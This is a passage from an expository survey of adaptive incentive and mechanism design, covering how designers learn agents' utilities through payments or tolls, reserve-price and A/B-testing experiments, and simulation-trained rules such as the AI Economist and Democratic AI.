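### Equilibrium, participation and control

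Snow and Krishnamurthy point out that the algorithm doesn't need agents to be in equilibrium. It uses whatever strategies the designer observes to find the φ with the smallest gap. If the agents follow some other rule, such as the logit rule in the first simulation, Snow and Krishnamurthy describe the result as a welfare improvement for those agents, not as a social optimum in equilibrium. This answers the objection that real agents may never reach an equilibrium, but a smaller gap doesn't guarantee higher welfare under any rule of behaviour.

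The paper treats protection against equilibria that the designer doesn't observe as a stricter goal than its own. The existence of several equilibria could also interfere with the search. If agents switch equilibria between the two trials of an update, the designer will attribute the change in the gap to the change in φ. The convergence theorem excludes this by assuming that the same φ always produces the same pattern of play. It also excludes agents who anticipate later updates, a case the paper leaves to future work.

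Agents are willing to take part under the added assumption that each has an action, such as transmitting nothing, that gives it the same utility as staying out, regardless of φ and what the others do. An agent in equilibrium then gets at least that utility, since it could otherwise switch to that action.

The assumption holds in both simulations, where an inactive firm earns zero. It fails when inactivity doesn't protect an agent from the others, as with the students who were harmed by TikTok although they didn't use it. In the two-firm example, each firm's utility is −€3.50 under the cap of 7 when both prices are €1. A firm that switched off its transmitter would still suffer interference, so it would leave the band altogether if it could earn zero by doing so.

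The method also requires the designer to impose a series of limits on every agent. Snow and Krishnamurthy consider this natural, because a designer already controls part of the system. To handle imperfect control, they propose including small errors in the limits among the robust version's worst cases, but they don't work out the details. A regulator that can cap each firm's transmission power could plausibly impose such limits, but a road authority can change a toll for everyone far more easily than it can ration each driver's trips at ten different levels.

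## What more can a designer learn by paying agents as they play?

A designer can learn more about agents by paying them as they play than by only watching them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of game A, both players defect. A designer who only watches learns that defecting is at least as good as cooperating when the other player defects, but not how large the difference is. The designer also learns nothing about how a player would respond to a cooperator, because nobody cooperates.

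Suppose the designer pays player 2 enough to cooperate, then raises a payment to player 1 for cooperating until player 1 switches from defecting, which happens at a payment of 2. Defecting against a cooperator is therefore worth 2 more to player 1 than cooperating. If player 2 defects instead, player 1 switches at a payment of 1. The designer has now measured how much player 1 gains by defecting, in the same unit as the payments, for situations that would not have arisen without the payments.

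### Why a simple search fails

This procedure assumes that agents respond at once to each new payment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, ask whether a designer can also learn the utilities of agents who are still learning. Their designer knows only which actions each agent has and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the designer sets a non-negative payment for each of an agent's actions and sends the agent a private signal. The agents then choose without seeing the payments in advance, and the designer observes their choices. The agents only have to be no-regret learners, whose regret under each signal stays below C√T over T rounds, for some constant C. They need not know their own utilities at the start or play an equilibrium.

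A designer who searches for the payment at which such agents switch actions can get the wrong answer. Suppose action A is worth 0.4 more than action B. The designer pays 0.8 for B, which makes B better by 0.4 per round, so after 100 rounds B has a lead of 40. The designer then cuts the payment to 0.2. A is now better by 0.2 per round, but an agent that picks whichever action would have earned more so far keeps choosing B for another 200 rounds, until B's lead is gone. From those rounds, the designer would wrongly conclude that a payment of 0.2 makes B the better choice. Yet the agent has almost no regret, because no fixed action would have done better than B over the whole period.

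Agents that adapt quickly cause a different problem, because by switching whenever the payments change they can earn more than any fixed action would have. An agent that is ahead by K can then choose badly for about K rounds before it has any regret, and the designer may learn nothing from those choices.

### Playing against the agent

Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the designer play a zero-sum game against the agent. The designer keeps the average payment across actions at 1 and tries to make the agent's total reward as small as possible, while the agent tries to make it as large as possible. Let u(a) be the utility of action a, measured relative to the agent's average over all its actions. If the designer pays

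p(a) = 1 − u(a)

then every action gives a total of exactly 1. Under any other payments with the same average, some action gives more than 1, and the agent can choose it. The designer's best strategy is therefore unique, and it equals minus the agent's utility plus a constant.

The designer can find this strategy without knowing u. After each round, it lowers the payment for each action in proportion to the agent's probability of choosing it, then adjusts the payments to restore the average and keep each one between 0 and 2.

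The agent in the last example has relative utilities of 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The designer starts by paying 1 for each action, and the agent chooses A. With a step size of 0.1, the designer takes 0.1 off A's payment and then adds 0.05 to both, so the payments become 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B. After four such updates they are 0.80 and 1.20, and the two actions are equally good for the agent. But A would still have earned the agent more over the past rounds, so the agent chooses it for nine rounds in all. In the ninth round the payments are 0.60 and 1.40, which makes B the better action in that round. The average payments over the nine rounds are exactly 0.80 and 1.20, and the difference of 0.40 is how much more A is worth to the agent than B.

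The general proof combines two regret bounds. The designer's updates are a no-regret algorithm, so the agent's average reward can't stay much above 1, the reward it would get under the payments 1 − u. The agent also has little regret, so no single action would have earned it much more than 1 on average. The actions' totals of utility and payment average 1, so if none is far above 1, none can be far below it. The average payments must therefore be close to 1 − u.

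### Using signals to learn from many agents

With several agents, the designer must keep the others' actions fixed while it learns one agent's utility. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them 2 for choosing it. Utilities differ by at most 1, so an agent loses at least 1 each time it disobeys, and its regret bound limits how often it can do so. The agent whose utility the designer is learning receives a different signal. Because the regret bound applies to each signal separately, rewards this agent earned earlier by following instructions can't offset bad choices now.

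The designer repeats this search for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. That takes four searches for two agents with two actions each, and 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 for ten drivers choosing between two roads. Zhang and colleagues prove that the designer can learn all utilities to within ε, up to strategic equivalence, in a number of rounds that is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions in the game, and proportional to 1/ε². M doubles with each additional driver, so the method suits only small games. Even for two agents with two actions each, the bound in the proof is about 500,000 rounds if ε = 0.1 and C = 1, ignoring constant factors.

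No method can improve much on the dependence on ε. An agent could act throughout as if its utilities were slightly different and still keep its regret below C√T, so the designer needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds to detect the difference.

Signals can also make the simple search work. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives agents a new context, or label, for every payment tested, and assumes that agents learn separately in each context, so earlier payments have no influence. To find the 0.4 gap between A and B, the designer first pays 0.25 for B in one context and 0.75 in another, for 256 rounds each if C = 1. The result at 0.25 may be inconclusive, because a payment near the true gap can leave the agent wavering. At 0.75 the agent must choose B at least three quarters of the time, so the designer learns that the gap is at most 0.83. The payments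 are far enough apart that at least one always gives a clear result, and each pair of tests cuts the remaining range by at least a sixth.

For a fixed number of agents, the number of rounds this method needs grows in proportion to M, compared with M³ in Zhang and colleagues' proof. However, it makes a stronger assumption about memory, that agents learn separately in each context. Software could keep a separate record for each context, but people are unlikely to forget what they have learned whenever a label changes.

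### Steering agents and what it costs

Once the designer has estimated the agents' utilities, it can steer them towards an outcome it wants. Zhang and colleagues give the designer its own utility for every outcome and measure its success by that utility minus the payments it makes. Their benchmark is the best correlated equilibrium with payments. In such an equilibrium, the designer draws a combination of actions at random, privately tells each agent its recommended action, and promises payments that ensure no agent gains by disobeying.

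Suppose mutual cooperation in game A is worth 10 to the designer, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The designer recommends cooperation to both players and promises to pay each 2 for complying, which offsets the gain from defecting. This leaves the designer with 10 − 4 = 6. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, the designer would do better to pay nothing and let both players defect.

A designer who starts without knowing the utilities learns them first, computes the best equilibrium for the estimated game, and adds a little to each promised payment in case the estimates are wrong. The designer also promises a large payment to any agent who complies when others don't, so agents need not worry about each other's mistakes. Over T rounds, the designer's average result falls short of the benchmark by an amount of order T^(−1/4), so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000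 times as many rounds. Even a designer who knew every utility in advance could not reliably beat the benchmark by more than a term of order T^(−1/2).

Learning is expensive as well as slow. In the zero-sum method, the payments for an agent's actions average 1 per round, as much as the full range of its utility. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some games the total payment must grow with the number of rounds, whatever the method. For example, if one agent prefers an action that makes everyone else's choices irrelevant, the designer must pay it to do something else in every informative round. A designer who can also charge agents could recover some of this money by subtracting the same amount from the payments for all of an agent's actions, which changes none of its choices as long as the agent can't leave.

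Yorulmaz and Başar extend steering to games in which agents move in turn, as in poker, and the designer sees only what happened in each round. The designer aims for the best outcome that agents would sustain without payments once they were following its recommendations, so the payments can shrink toward zero. The shortfall is again of order T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, but average payments fall only as T^(−1/8), so halving them takes about 256 times as many rounds.

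### Designers who cannot pay

Without payments, steering can be impossible. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who can influence a no-regret learner only through its own moves. The player wants its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to a single strategy and letting the learner respond. Earlier work showed that a player who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value in most games.

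A player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has no method that works against every no-regret learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the player uses, there is some no-regret learner against which the player succeeds in one game but falls short by a fixed amount per round in the other. The player can succeed if it knows more about how the learner adapts, for instance if the learner has only two actions and always adjusts in the direction that raises its payoff.

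Where learning is possible, it can be extremely slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions in which a player needs a number of rounds exponential in M to find its best commitment against some common no-regret learners. A polynomial number is enough against no-swap-regret learners, which meet a stricter standard. Such a learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with a different action.

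Payments help because the designer knows their effect exactly. A payment of 0.3 for action B raises any agent's payoff from B by 0.3. A player's move in the game also changes the agent's payoffs, but by amounts that the player is still trying to learn.

### Tolls based on measured externalities

A designer who wants to maximise welfare also needs to know how agents affect each other. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, assume that it can measure these effects. Agent i pays pᵢ for each unit of its action, and the designer repeatedly moves pᵢ towards the current externality eᵢ:

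pᵢ′ = (1 − b)pᵢ + b eᵢ

Here eᵢ is what one more unit of agent i's action would cost society, minus what it would cost agent i itself, and b sets the speed of adjustment. If the payments settle, each agent pays for the marginal harm it does to others. Its own marginal cost plus the payment then equals society's marginal cost, so selfish agents choose what is best for society. This conclusion requires a convex social cost and a single equilibrium for each set of payments. The designer must also adjust the payments more slowly than the agents adjust their actions, so that the agents stay close to equilibrium.

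Imagine one unit of traffic, made up of many drivers, and two roads. The first takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the second always takes 1 hour. Without a toll, the first road is never slower, so everybody takes it and total travel time is 1. Now add a toll on the first road that drivers find as costly as p hours of travel. They spread out until x + p = 1, so x = 1 − p. An additional driver slows down all x drivers on the first road, where travel time rises one for one with traffic, so the externality is x × 1 = 1 − p. The toll update is therefore

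p′ = (1 − b)p + b(1 − p)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2b)(p − 1/2), so the toll converges to 1/2 for any b between 0 and 1. With b = 1/4, each update halves the toll's distance from 1/2.

| Updates | Toll | Share on the first road | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 56.3% | 0.754 |
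| Limit | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 |

Total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, so the toll ends up at its best level. The whole gain of 1/4 goes to the authority as toll revenue, so the drivers are no better off until the authority spends that revenue on them. Those on the first road travel for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the rest still travel for an hour.

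In this example the toll converges from any starting point between 0 and 1. For general road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence only when tolls start close enough to the right ones. They also assume that travel time on every road rises with traffic, so a road with a constant travel time is a limiting case.

Their rule can succeed where a designer who follows the slope of total travel time gets stuck. Suppose each of two roads takes as many hours as the amount of traffic on it, and the tolls are 3 and 0. Everyone uses the free road, and small changes in either toll don't move anyone, so the slope is zero and the designer stops. The externality rule charges for congestion where it occurs. With b = 1/2, the tolls become 1.5 and 0.5, and then 0.75 and 0.75. Drivers then split evenly between the roads, and total travel time falls from 1 to 1/2.

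To apply the rule, a road authority must know how many cars are on each road and how much one more car would slow the others at that level of traffic. It must also express this delay in the same unit as the toll. It doesn't need to know the full relationship between traffic and delay, or how drivers choose their routes.

Traffic counts alone would not be enough to find the best toll. Suppose the first road always took 1 hour, and the second took 1 + y hours when a share y of the drivers used it. A toll of p on the first road would again leave a share 1 − p of the drivers on that road, but the best toll would be zero, and a toll of 1/2 would raise total travel time from 1 to 1.25.

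Outside road networks, the rule can require the designer to know much more. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) states that the designer must know the slopes of its own cost function and every agent's cost function at the current actions. The agents' slopes are private information in many settings where a designer would want to use the method.

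The 2025 version includes an exception from energy systems. If each household's private cost depends only on its own consumption, and social cost is the sum of these private costs and a public cost, the private costs cancel out of the externality. The operator then needs only the marginal public cost, such as the strain on the grid. Maheshwari and colleagues leave estimating the required quantities from agents' actions alone to future work. Strategic equivalence makes this impossible unless the designer assumes something about the form of the utilities.

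### Learning the parameters of a known utility function

Ratliff and Fiez (2018) make such an assumption in *Adaptive Incentive Design*. Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of functions the designer knows, so the designer has to learn only the weights. In equilibrium, an agent's marginal cost and marginal payment add up to zero. Because the designer set the payment, each equilibrium it observes gives it a linear equation for the weights.

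In the earlier radio example, firm 1 uses 5 units of power at a price of €3 and 4 units at €4. If the regulator knows that the firm's gain from using a units has the form αa − βa²/2, it can work out α and β from these choices. The firm increases its power until the gain from a little more, α − βa per unit, equals the price. This gives α − 5β = 3 and α − 4β = 4, so β = 1 and α = 8. The regulator can then predict that a price of €6 would reduce the firm's power to 2 units, although it has never tried that price. Firm 1 also loses €4 for each unit that firm 2 uses, but this loss appears in neither equation because firm 1 cannot change it.

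Ratliff and Fiez's designer first decides which actions it wants, as if it could choose them for the agents. After each round it updates its estimates of the weights and sets payments that would make the desired actions an equilibrium if the estimates were right. Without noise, the estimates converge to the true weights exponentially fast, provided the observations remain informative about every weight. The method also works when agents adjust their actions by a simple rule instead of playing an equilibrium, as long as the designer knows the form of that rule.

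To keep the observations informative, the designer must keep experimenting, which disturbs the outcome the designer wants. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, show that the designer can experiment less and less over time. After t rounds, the error in the weights is of order 1/√t. The squared excess in social cost, summed over all rounds, grows as √t log t, so its average per round tends to zero.

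They assume that an agent's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's actions. With ten agents and a degree-two polynomial, the designer must learn 66 weights per agent, far fewer than the thousands of searches needed for ten drivers and two roads. The model omits any part of an agent's cost that doesn't depend on that agent's own action, which Vasileiou and colleagues call "strategically irrelevant". *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) treats a simpler case, in which an agent's cost doesn't depend on other agents' actions.

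In many problems today's actions also affect tomorrow's conditions, as when several countries pollute the same river. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems. A shared state, such as the level of pollution, changes linearly with the agents' actions. Each agent's cost rises with the square of its own effort and the square of the state's distance from the agent's private target. The designer knows how actions change the state but not the agents' targets or the weights in their costs. It taxes or subsidises both the state and the actions, and adds random changes that shrink over time.

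Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that total regret, the excess social cost compared with a fully informed designer, grows more slowly than the number of seasons (rounds of play). The net sum of taxes and subsidies also grows more slowly than the number of seasons, so on average the two nearly balance. Green and Laffont's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns mechanisms in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Here agents report nothing, and the model assumes that they respond only to the current season's payments.

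Convergence is slower when the state takes more numbers to describe. If it takes n numbers, average regret over H seasons falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) at the best rate of experimentation. Cutting regret to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many seasons if n = 1, and 100,000 times as many if n = 2.

### Where the goal comes from

All of these methods need someone to supply either the designer's goal or the externality, because agents' responses to payments do not reveal it.

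| Method | What the designer learns from behaviour | What it must have from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' payments | How much each agent gains by changing its own action | Its own utility for every outcome |
| Maheshwari and colleagues' tolls | How agents' actions respond to tolls | The marginal effect of each action on others |
| Ratliff and Fiez's regression | The weights in each agent's cost | The form of the costs, and the desired actions |
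| Zhang, Li and colleagues' dynamic incentives | Each agent's target and weights | How the state changes, the form of the costs, and the social cost |

In the steering example, the designer paid for cooperation in game A because it valued that outcome at 10. If it wanted to maximise the players' welfare instead, it could not determine whether to pay from the gaps it had measured, because those gaps are the same in game B, where cooperation makes both players worse off.

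A designer can sometimes calculate the missing externality by assuming a form for the agents' utility. Suppose a town removes 3 tonnes of pollution from a shared lake without a subsidy, and 5 tonnes with a subsidy of €2 per tonne. If the cost of removal is proportional to the square of the amount, then removing a tonne is worth €3 to the town. If the town also cares only about how clean the lake is, a tonne removed by its neighbour must be worth €3 to it as well, which gives the designer the externality. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' model, agents likewise affect each other only through the shared state. But a town that did not care about the lake, and instead took €3 worth of pride in each tonne it removed, would respond to the subsidy in the same way.

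## What if the designer optimises something measurable instead of welfare?

Designers usually avoid guessing at agents' utilities by choosing a target they can measure, such as revenue, votes or money earned. They try different rules on real people or in a simulation, and keep the one that scores best. They still need to know how agents respond to each rule, but not how much the agents value the outcomes. The rule with the best score may leave the agents worse off.

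### Revenue from better reserve prices

Until 2008, Yahoo charged a minimum of 10 cents per click for search adverts, whatever the keyword. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, tested whether reserve prices based on Myerson's theory would earn more. For each keyword, they estimated the distribution of advertisers' values from past bids and calculated the best reserve price from it. As a precaution, they moved the reserve price only part of the way from 10 cents to the calculated one. The experiment covered about 460,000 keywords, and a random 5% of them kept the old price as a control group.

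Ostrovsky and Schwarz report that revenue rose substantially. Roughgarden's *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* (2016) puts the increase at several percent and adds that the new prices worked best for valuable keywords with few bidders. The theory predicts this, because competition already pushes prices up when there are many bidders. If values are uniform on [0, 1], the best reserve price raises revenue by 25% with two bidders, but by only about 0.01% with ten.

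*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a larger effect from a field experiment, in which reserve prices raised a major publisher's revenue by 35% compared with having none. The experiment also produced evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of displays to reach enough people. Their bids may therefore reflect that need as well as the value of a single display, which would make it harder to infer values from bids.

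A reserve price can increase revenue while reducing welfare, so a company that judged it by revenue alone would count it as a success. With two bidders and uniform values, a reserve price of 1/2 raises average revenue from 0.333 to 0.417. But the item stays unsold a quarter of the time, so welfare falls from 0.667 to 0.583, and the bidders' combined gain halves.

One argument for targeting revenue is that it sets a lower bound on welfare. If bidders take part freely and don't care who wins when they lose, none of them expects to pay more than the item is worth to them, so average welfare is at least as high as average revenue. But raising revenue doesn't necessarily raise welfare, as the example shows.

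### Why a small test can mislead

Internet companies often compare two designs with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. The comparison is fair if each user responds to the design they receive. But Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov point out in *A/B Testing of Auctions* (2016) that advertisers usually submit their bids before the company decides which rule to apply, so they are responding to the mixture of the two rules.

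Suppose two advertisers value a display at anything from €0 to €1, with every value equally likely, and pay their own bid whenever their advert appears. Rule A shows only the higher bidder's advert, and rule B shows both. A company selling the displays applies rule B to a random 1% of auctions. Advertisers hardly adjust to such a rare event, so they keep bidding about half their value. Rule A then earns €0.33 per auction and rule B earns €0.49, because both advertisers pay. The company would conclude that rule B earns about 50% more. But if it used rule B everywhere, every advert would appear whatever the bid, so advertisers would bid almost nothing and revenue would disappear.

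Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov correct for this by assuming that bidders are in equilibrium for the mixture. Each bid in the test then implies a value, as in the earlier first-price example, and that value can be used to calculate what the advertiser would bid if rule B applied everywhere. Their formula estimates the revenue of rule B as a weighted average of the sorted bids, without estimating anyone's value. They prove that its accuracy is comparable to that of an ideal test in which the two groups of bidders don't interfere with each other. The method covers auctions whose outcome depends only on how the bids rank. It also relies on bidders being in equilibrium, and Nekipelov and colleagues raised doubts about whether advertisers on Bing are.

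Ostrovsky and Schwarz largely avoided the problem by assigning whole keywords to one group or the other, so an advertiser bidding on a keyword faced a single reserve price. But even a well-designed test only measures the effects of the rules it includes. In *Mechanism Design for Data Science* (2014), Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov note that bidders who value an item below the reserve price don't bid, so the seller can't tell from its records whether a lower reserve price would earn more. To keep learning, the seller has to give up some revenue and run an auction in which these bidders also bid.

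### Searching for rules in a simulation

A designer who can't experiment on real agents can simulate them. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman did this in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006) for a trading competition in which six computer programs bought components, assembled computers and sold them for profit. Many programs bought huge quantities of components on the first day. The organisers tried to discourage this by changing several rules, including the charge for storing components, but the rush continued.

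The researchers simulated the game with different storage charges and purchasing strategies, and estimated how much the programs would buy on the first day in equilibrium at each charge. They concluded that no reasonable charge was likely to stop the rush. The organisers' target was easy to observe, and the researchers could use the simulation to test whether changing the charge would achieve it. They could also predict the programs' behaviour more easily than a regulator could predict people's, because the competition's rules defined success as profit.

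Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, used simulation to design income taxes. Their simulated economy has four or ten agents who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses over ten tax years. Each agent is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn a higher reward. An agent's reward comes from its utility:

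u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

Here C is the agent's money, L is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Another network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner sees the agents' trades but not their skills. Its reward is either an average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on lower earners, or equality multiplied by productivity.

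Training the agents and the planner together is unstable, because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do, and the planner judges taxes by the behaviour of agents who may not have adapted yet. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduce labour costs and then taxes gradually. Tax rates are highly random at first, so that agents learn to respond to many schedules. The planner begins to optimise only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve welfare.

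In a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner set nearly the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in that setting. In the full simulation with four agents, the planner's taxes beat the formula's by 8% on weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula does worse in the full simulation because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the planner raised the rate on the highest earner, that agent bought fewer materials, and the poorer agents who sold them lost income. Agents also learned to move income between years to pay less tax, but the planner's taxes still did better than the formula's.

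These results don't solve the problem of unknown utilities, because the researchers wrote the utility function themselves and calculated the planner's reward from it. Their choice of η strongly affects both how hard agents work and how much good redistribution does. When one agent has half as much money as another, an extra coin is worth 1.4 times as much to the poorer agent if η is 0.5, and four times as much if η is 2. A government would have to get η and each person's disutility of labour from another source. Zheng and colleagues state that their conclusions are not meant for use in the real world.

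In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) doubt that the simulated agents behave enough like people. They note that the original study recommended taxes above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. They add that an early version of the study tested the taxes on human volunteers, with equivocal results.

### Inferring hidden traits

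*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) brings the simulation closer to the problem of unknown preferences, because the planner isn't given each agent's traits, such as its skills or the resources it wants. One network infers the traits from complete records of past behaviour, choosing those that best help to predict what happens next. A second network learns to estimate those traits from the beginning of a record, so that the planner can use them while the interaction is still going on. The planner trains on the resulting model of the agents, so it needs less experience with the agents themselves.

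The researchers tested the method on three simulated problems. The planner had to place five facilities for eight agents, arrange four agents into teams, and set taxes in the AI Economist's simulation. The method achieved better results than standard reinforcement learning methods in all three, and learned faster in the two for which the paper reports training steps. In the tax simulation, it matched one of these methods on productivity while achieving much more equality.

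The method uses behaviour to predict how agents will respond, not to find out what is good for them. In general, the planner's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, which the researchers supply. In the facility problem, the reward is the number of visits. A real planner could also count visits, but the count would not show how much each visit was worth or how much anyone minded living next to the facility.

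### Designing a rule that people vote for

Another approach lets the agents vote on whole outcomes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to design a rule that people would vote for.

Their participants played an investment game for real money in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divided it among the players.

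Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The rich player contributes 5 and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs, so the fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins. The table shows how three standard rules would divide it.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.00 | 6.40 |
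| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of their coins that players contribute | 3.89 | 7.77 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins per coin contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins per coin, which encourages contributions but preserves inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule helps poorer players, but the rich player in this example contributes 5 coins and gets back less than 4. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player did not.

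Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They collected games from about 4,000 people and trained networks to imitate them. Each network predicts a player's next contribution from what everyone has contributed and received so far.
2. They modelled votes. Real votes depended most on a player's payouts as a share of the coins that player started with. If one rule pays a simulated player more by one full endowment over the ten rounds, that player votes for it with a probability of about 80%.
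3. They trained another network to divide the fund so as to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten all the other standard rules and mixtures of them in a simulated tournament.
4. They tested the result on new people, who played under two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers could add the new data to the old and repeat the process.

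The learned rule won against every rival overall.

| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |

The paper reports 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, but its overall total implies 3,284. The researchers also trained 61 former players to referee by dividing the fund by hand, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the learned rule to these referees. The referees did too little to reward poorer players for contributing most of what they had.

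The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. People can understand it because the researchers gave the network no memory, so its decisions depend only on the current round.

### Can a majority outvote a minority it harms?

A popular rule can still reduce welfare. Suppose a new rule gives three players one more coin each and costs the fourth player 10 coins. It wins 75% of the votes, although the group loses 7 coins in total. The votes in the investment game were open to this problem because people voted mainly for their own benefit. In a survey after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was their answer about which rule would be better for them individually.

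The rule trained on selfish players came close to this example. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost out too. A minority in this game has some protection because the majority needs its money, but people who can't withhold anything the majority needs don't have this protection.

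Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority, though they consider it less serious in their game, where the outnumbered player has the most money. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the network's objective, similar to those many countries have in law. That would prevent the worst cases, but somebody would have to decide how much protection is enough, and a majority vote can't be relied on to settle that fairly. Tacchetti and colleagues add that researchers choose whose votes to collect and how to combine them, and that voting alone leaves out the deliberation and institutions that democracies depend on.

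### Maximising the money people take home

The same research group later replaced votes with money as the objective. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a common pool of coins. In each round, a rule allocates coins from the pool to four players, who choose how many to return and keep the rest. Returned coins grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 coins.

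If the rule hands out the whole pool, players can keep it full by returning about 143 coins, which grow back to 200. That leaves them 57 coins in every round. If they keep everything, they get 200 coins once and the game ends. Each player would prefer that the others return the coins.

The researchers trained a network to maximise the total players take home, again using networks that imitated people. They then tested it on 640 new participants, with 40 groups playing under each of four rules for up to 40 rounds.

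- Equal shares usually led to collapse. Only 5% of groups still had all four players active at the end.
- Shares in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of the games going, but never with all four players. Someone who returned nothing received nothing, and so could never return anything again.
- A half-and-half mixture of these two rules kept all four players active in 30% of groups.
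- The learned rule kept 65% of the games going, more than half of them with all four players.

Players took home about 150% more under the learned rule than under proportional shares, the best of the other three rules. Inequality was also lower. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for proportional shares. The learned rule was more or less generous depending on the size of the pool. It often stopped giving to players who returned too little, but resumed after a short time.

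Total money is a better measure of welfare than revenue here, because it counts what all the players receive. But it treats a coin as equally valuable to every player, and it leaves out anything else they care about. The researchers also wrote a simpler rule that imitates the network and is easier to explain. It sustained the pool as well as the network did and players liked it more, which suggests that they cared about more than their earnings.

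*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, where each person is also a small local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours. The planner again influences cooperation only by how it allocates resources.

### Imitated people under new rules

A rule trained on simulated people will work on real ones only if both respond to it in the same way. This is hard to ensure because the search is meant to find rules that nobody has tried. In the two-road example, if a network is trained only on tolls below €1, both drivers take the highway in all of its training data. That data contains no evidence that one of them will leave when the toll rises to €2.

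Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because the designer needs a good model of people to find the right mechanism, but needs data from that mechanism to build the model. They also warn that a model trained to imitate people's behaviour misses jumps from one equilibrium to another. For example, few people want a telephone when hardly anyone else has one, but many do once enough others have one. A model trained on data from the early years would not predict that jump.

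Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relationships found in past data may no longer hold when policy changes. Zheng and colleagues avoid it by letting their simulated agents learn the best response to each new tax. But this works only if the agents have the right utility function and real people respond as well as the agents do. In the investment game, the rule trained on selfish players lost to the one trained on imitations of people, although the two did not differ reliably when everyone started with the same number of coins.

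The imitations had problems too. Koster and colleagues' preprint gives both the expected and the actual votes for the learned rule against the liberal egalitarian rule.

| Coins per round | Share of simulated votes | Share of real votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

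The simulation predicted that the learned rule would win narrowly in every case. Real players rejected it when inequality was greatest and strongly preferred it when there was none. The table doesn't show whether the simulation was wrong about players' contributions or their votes.

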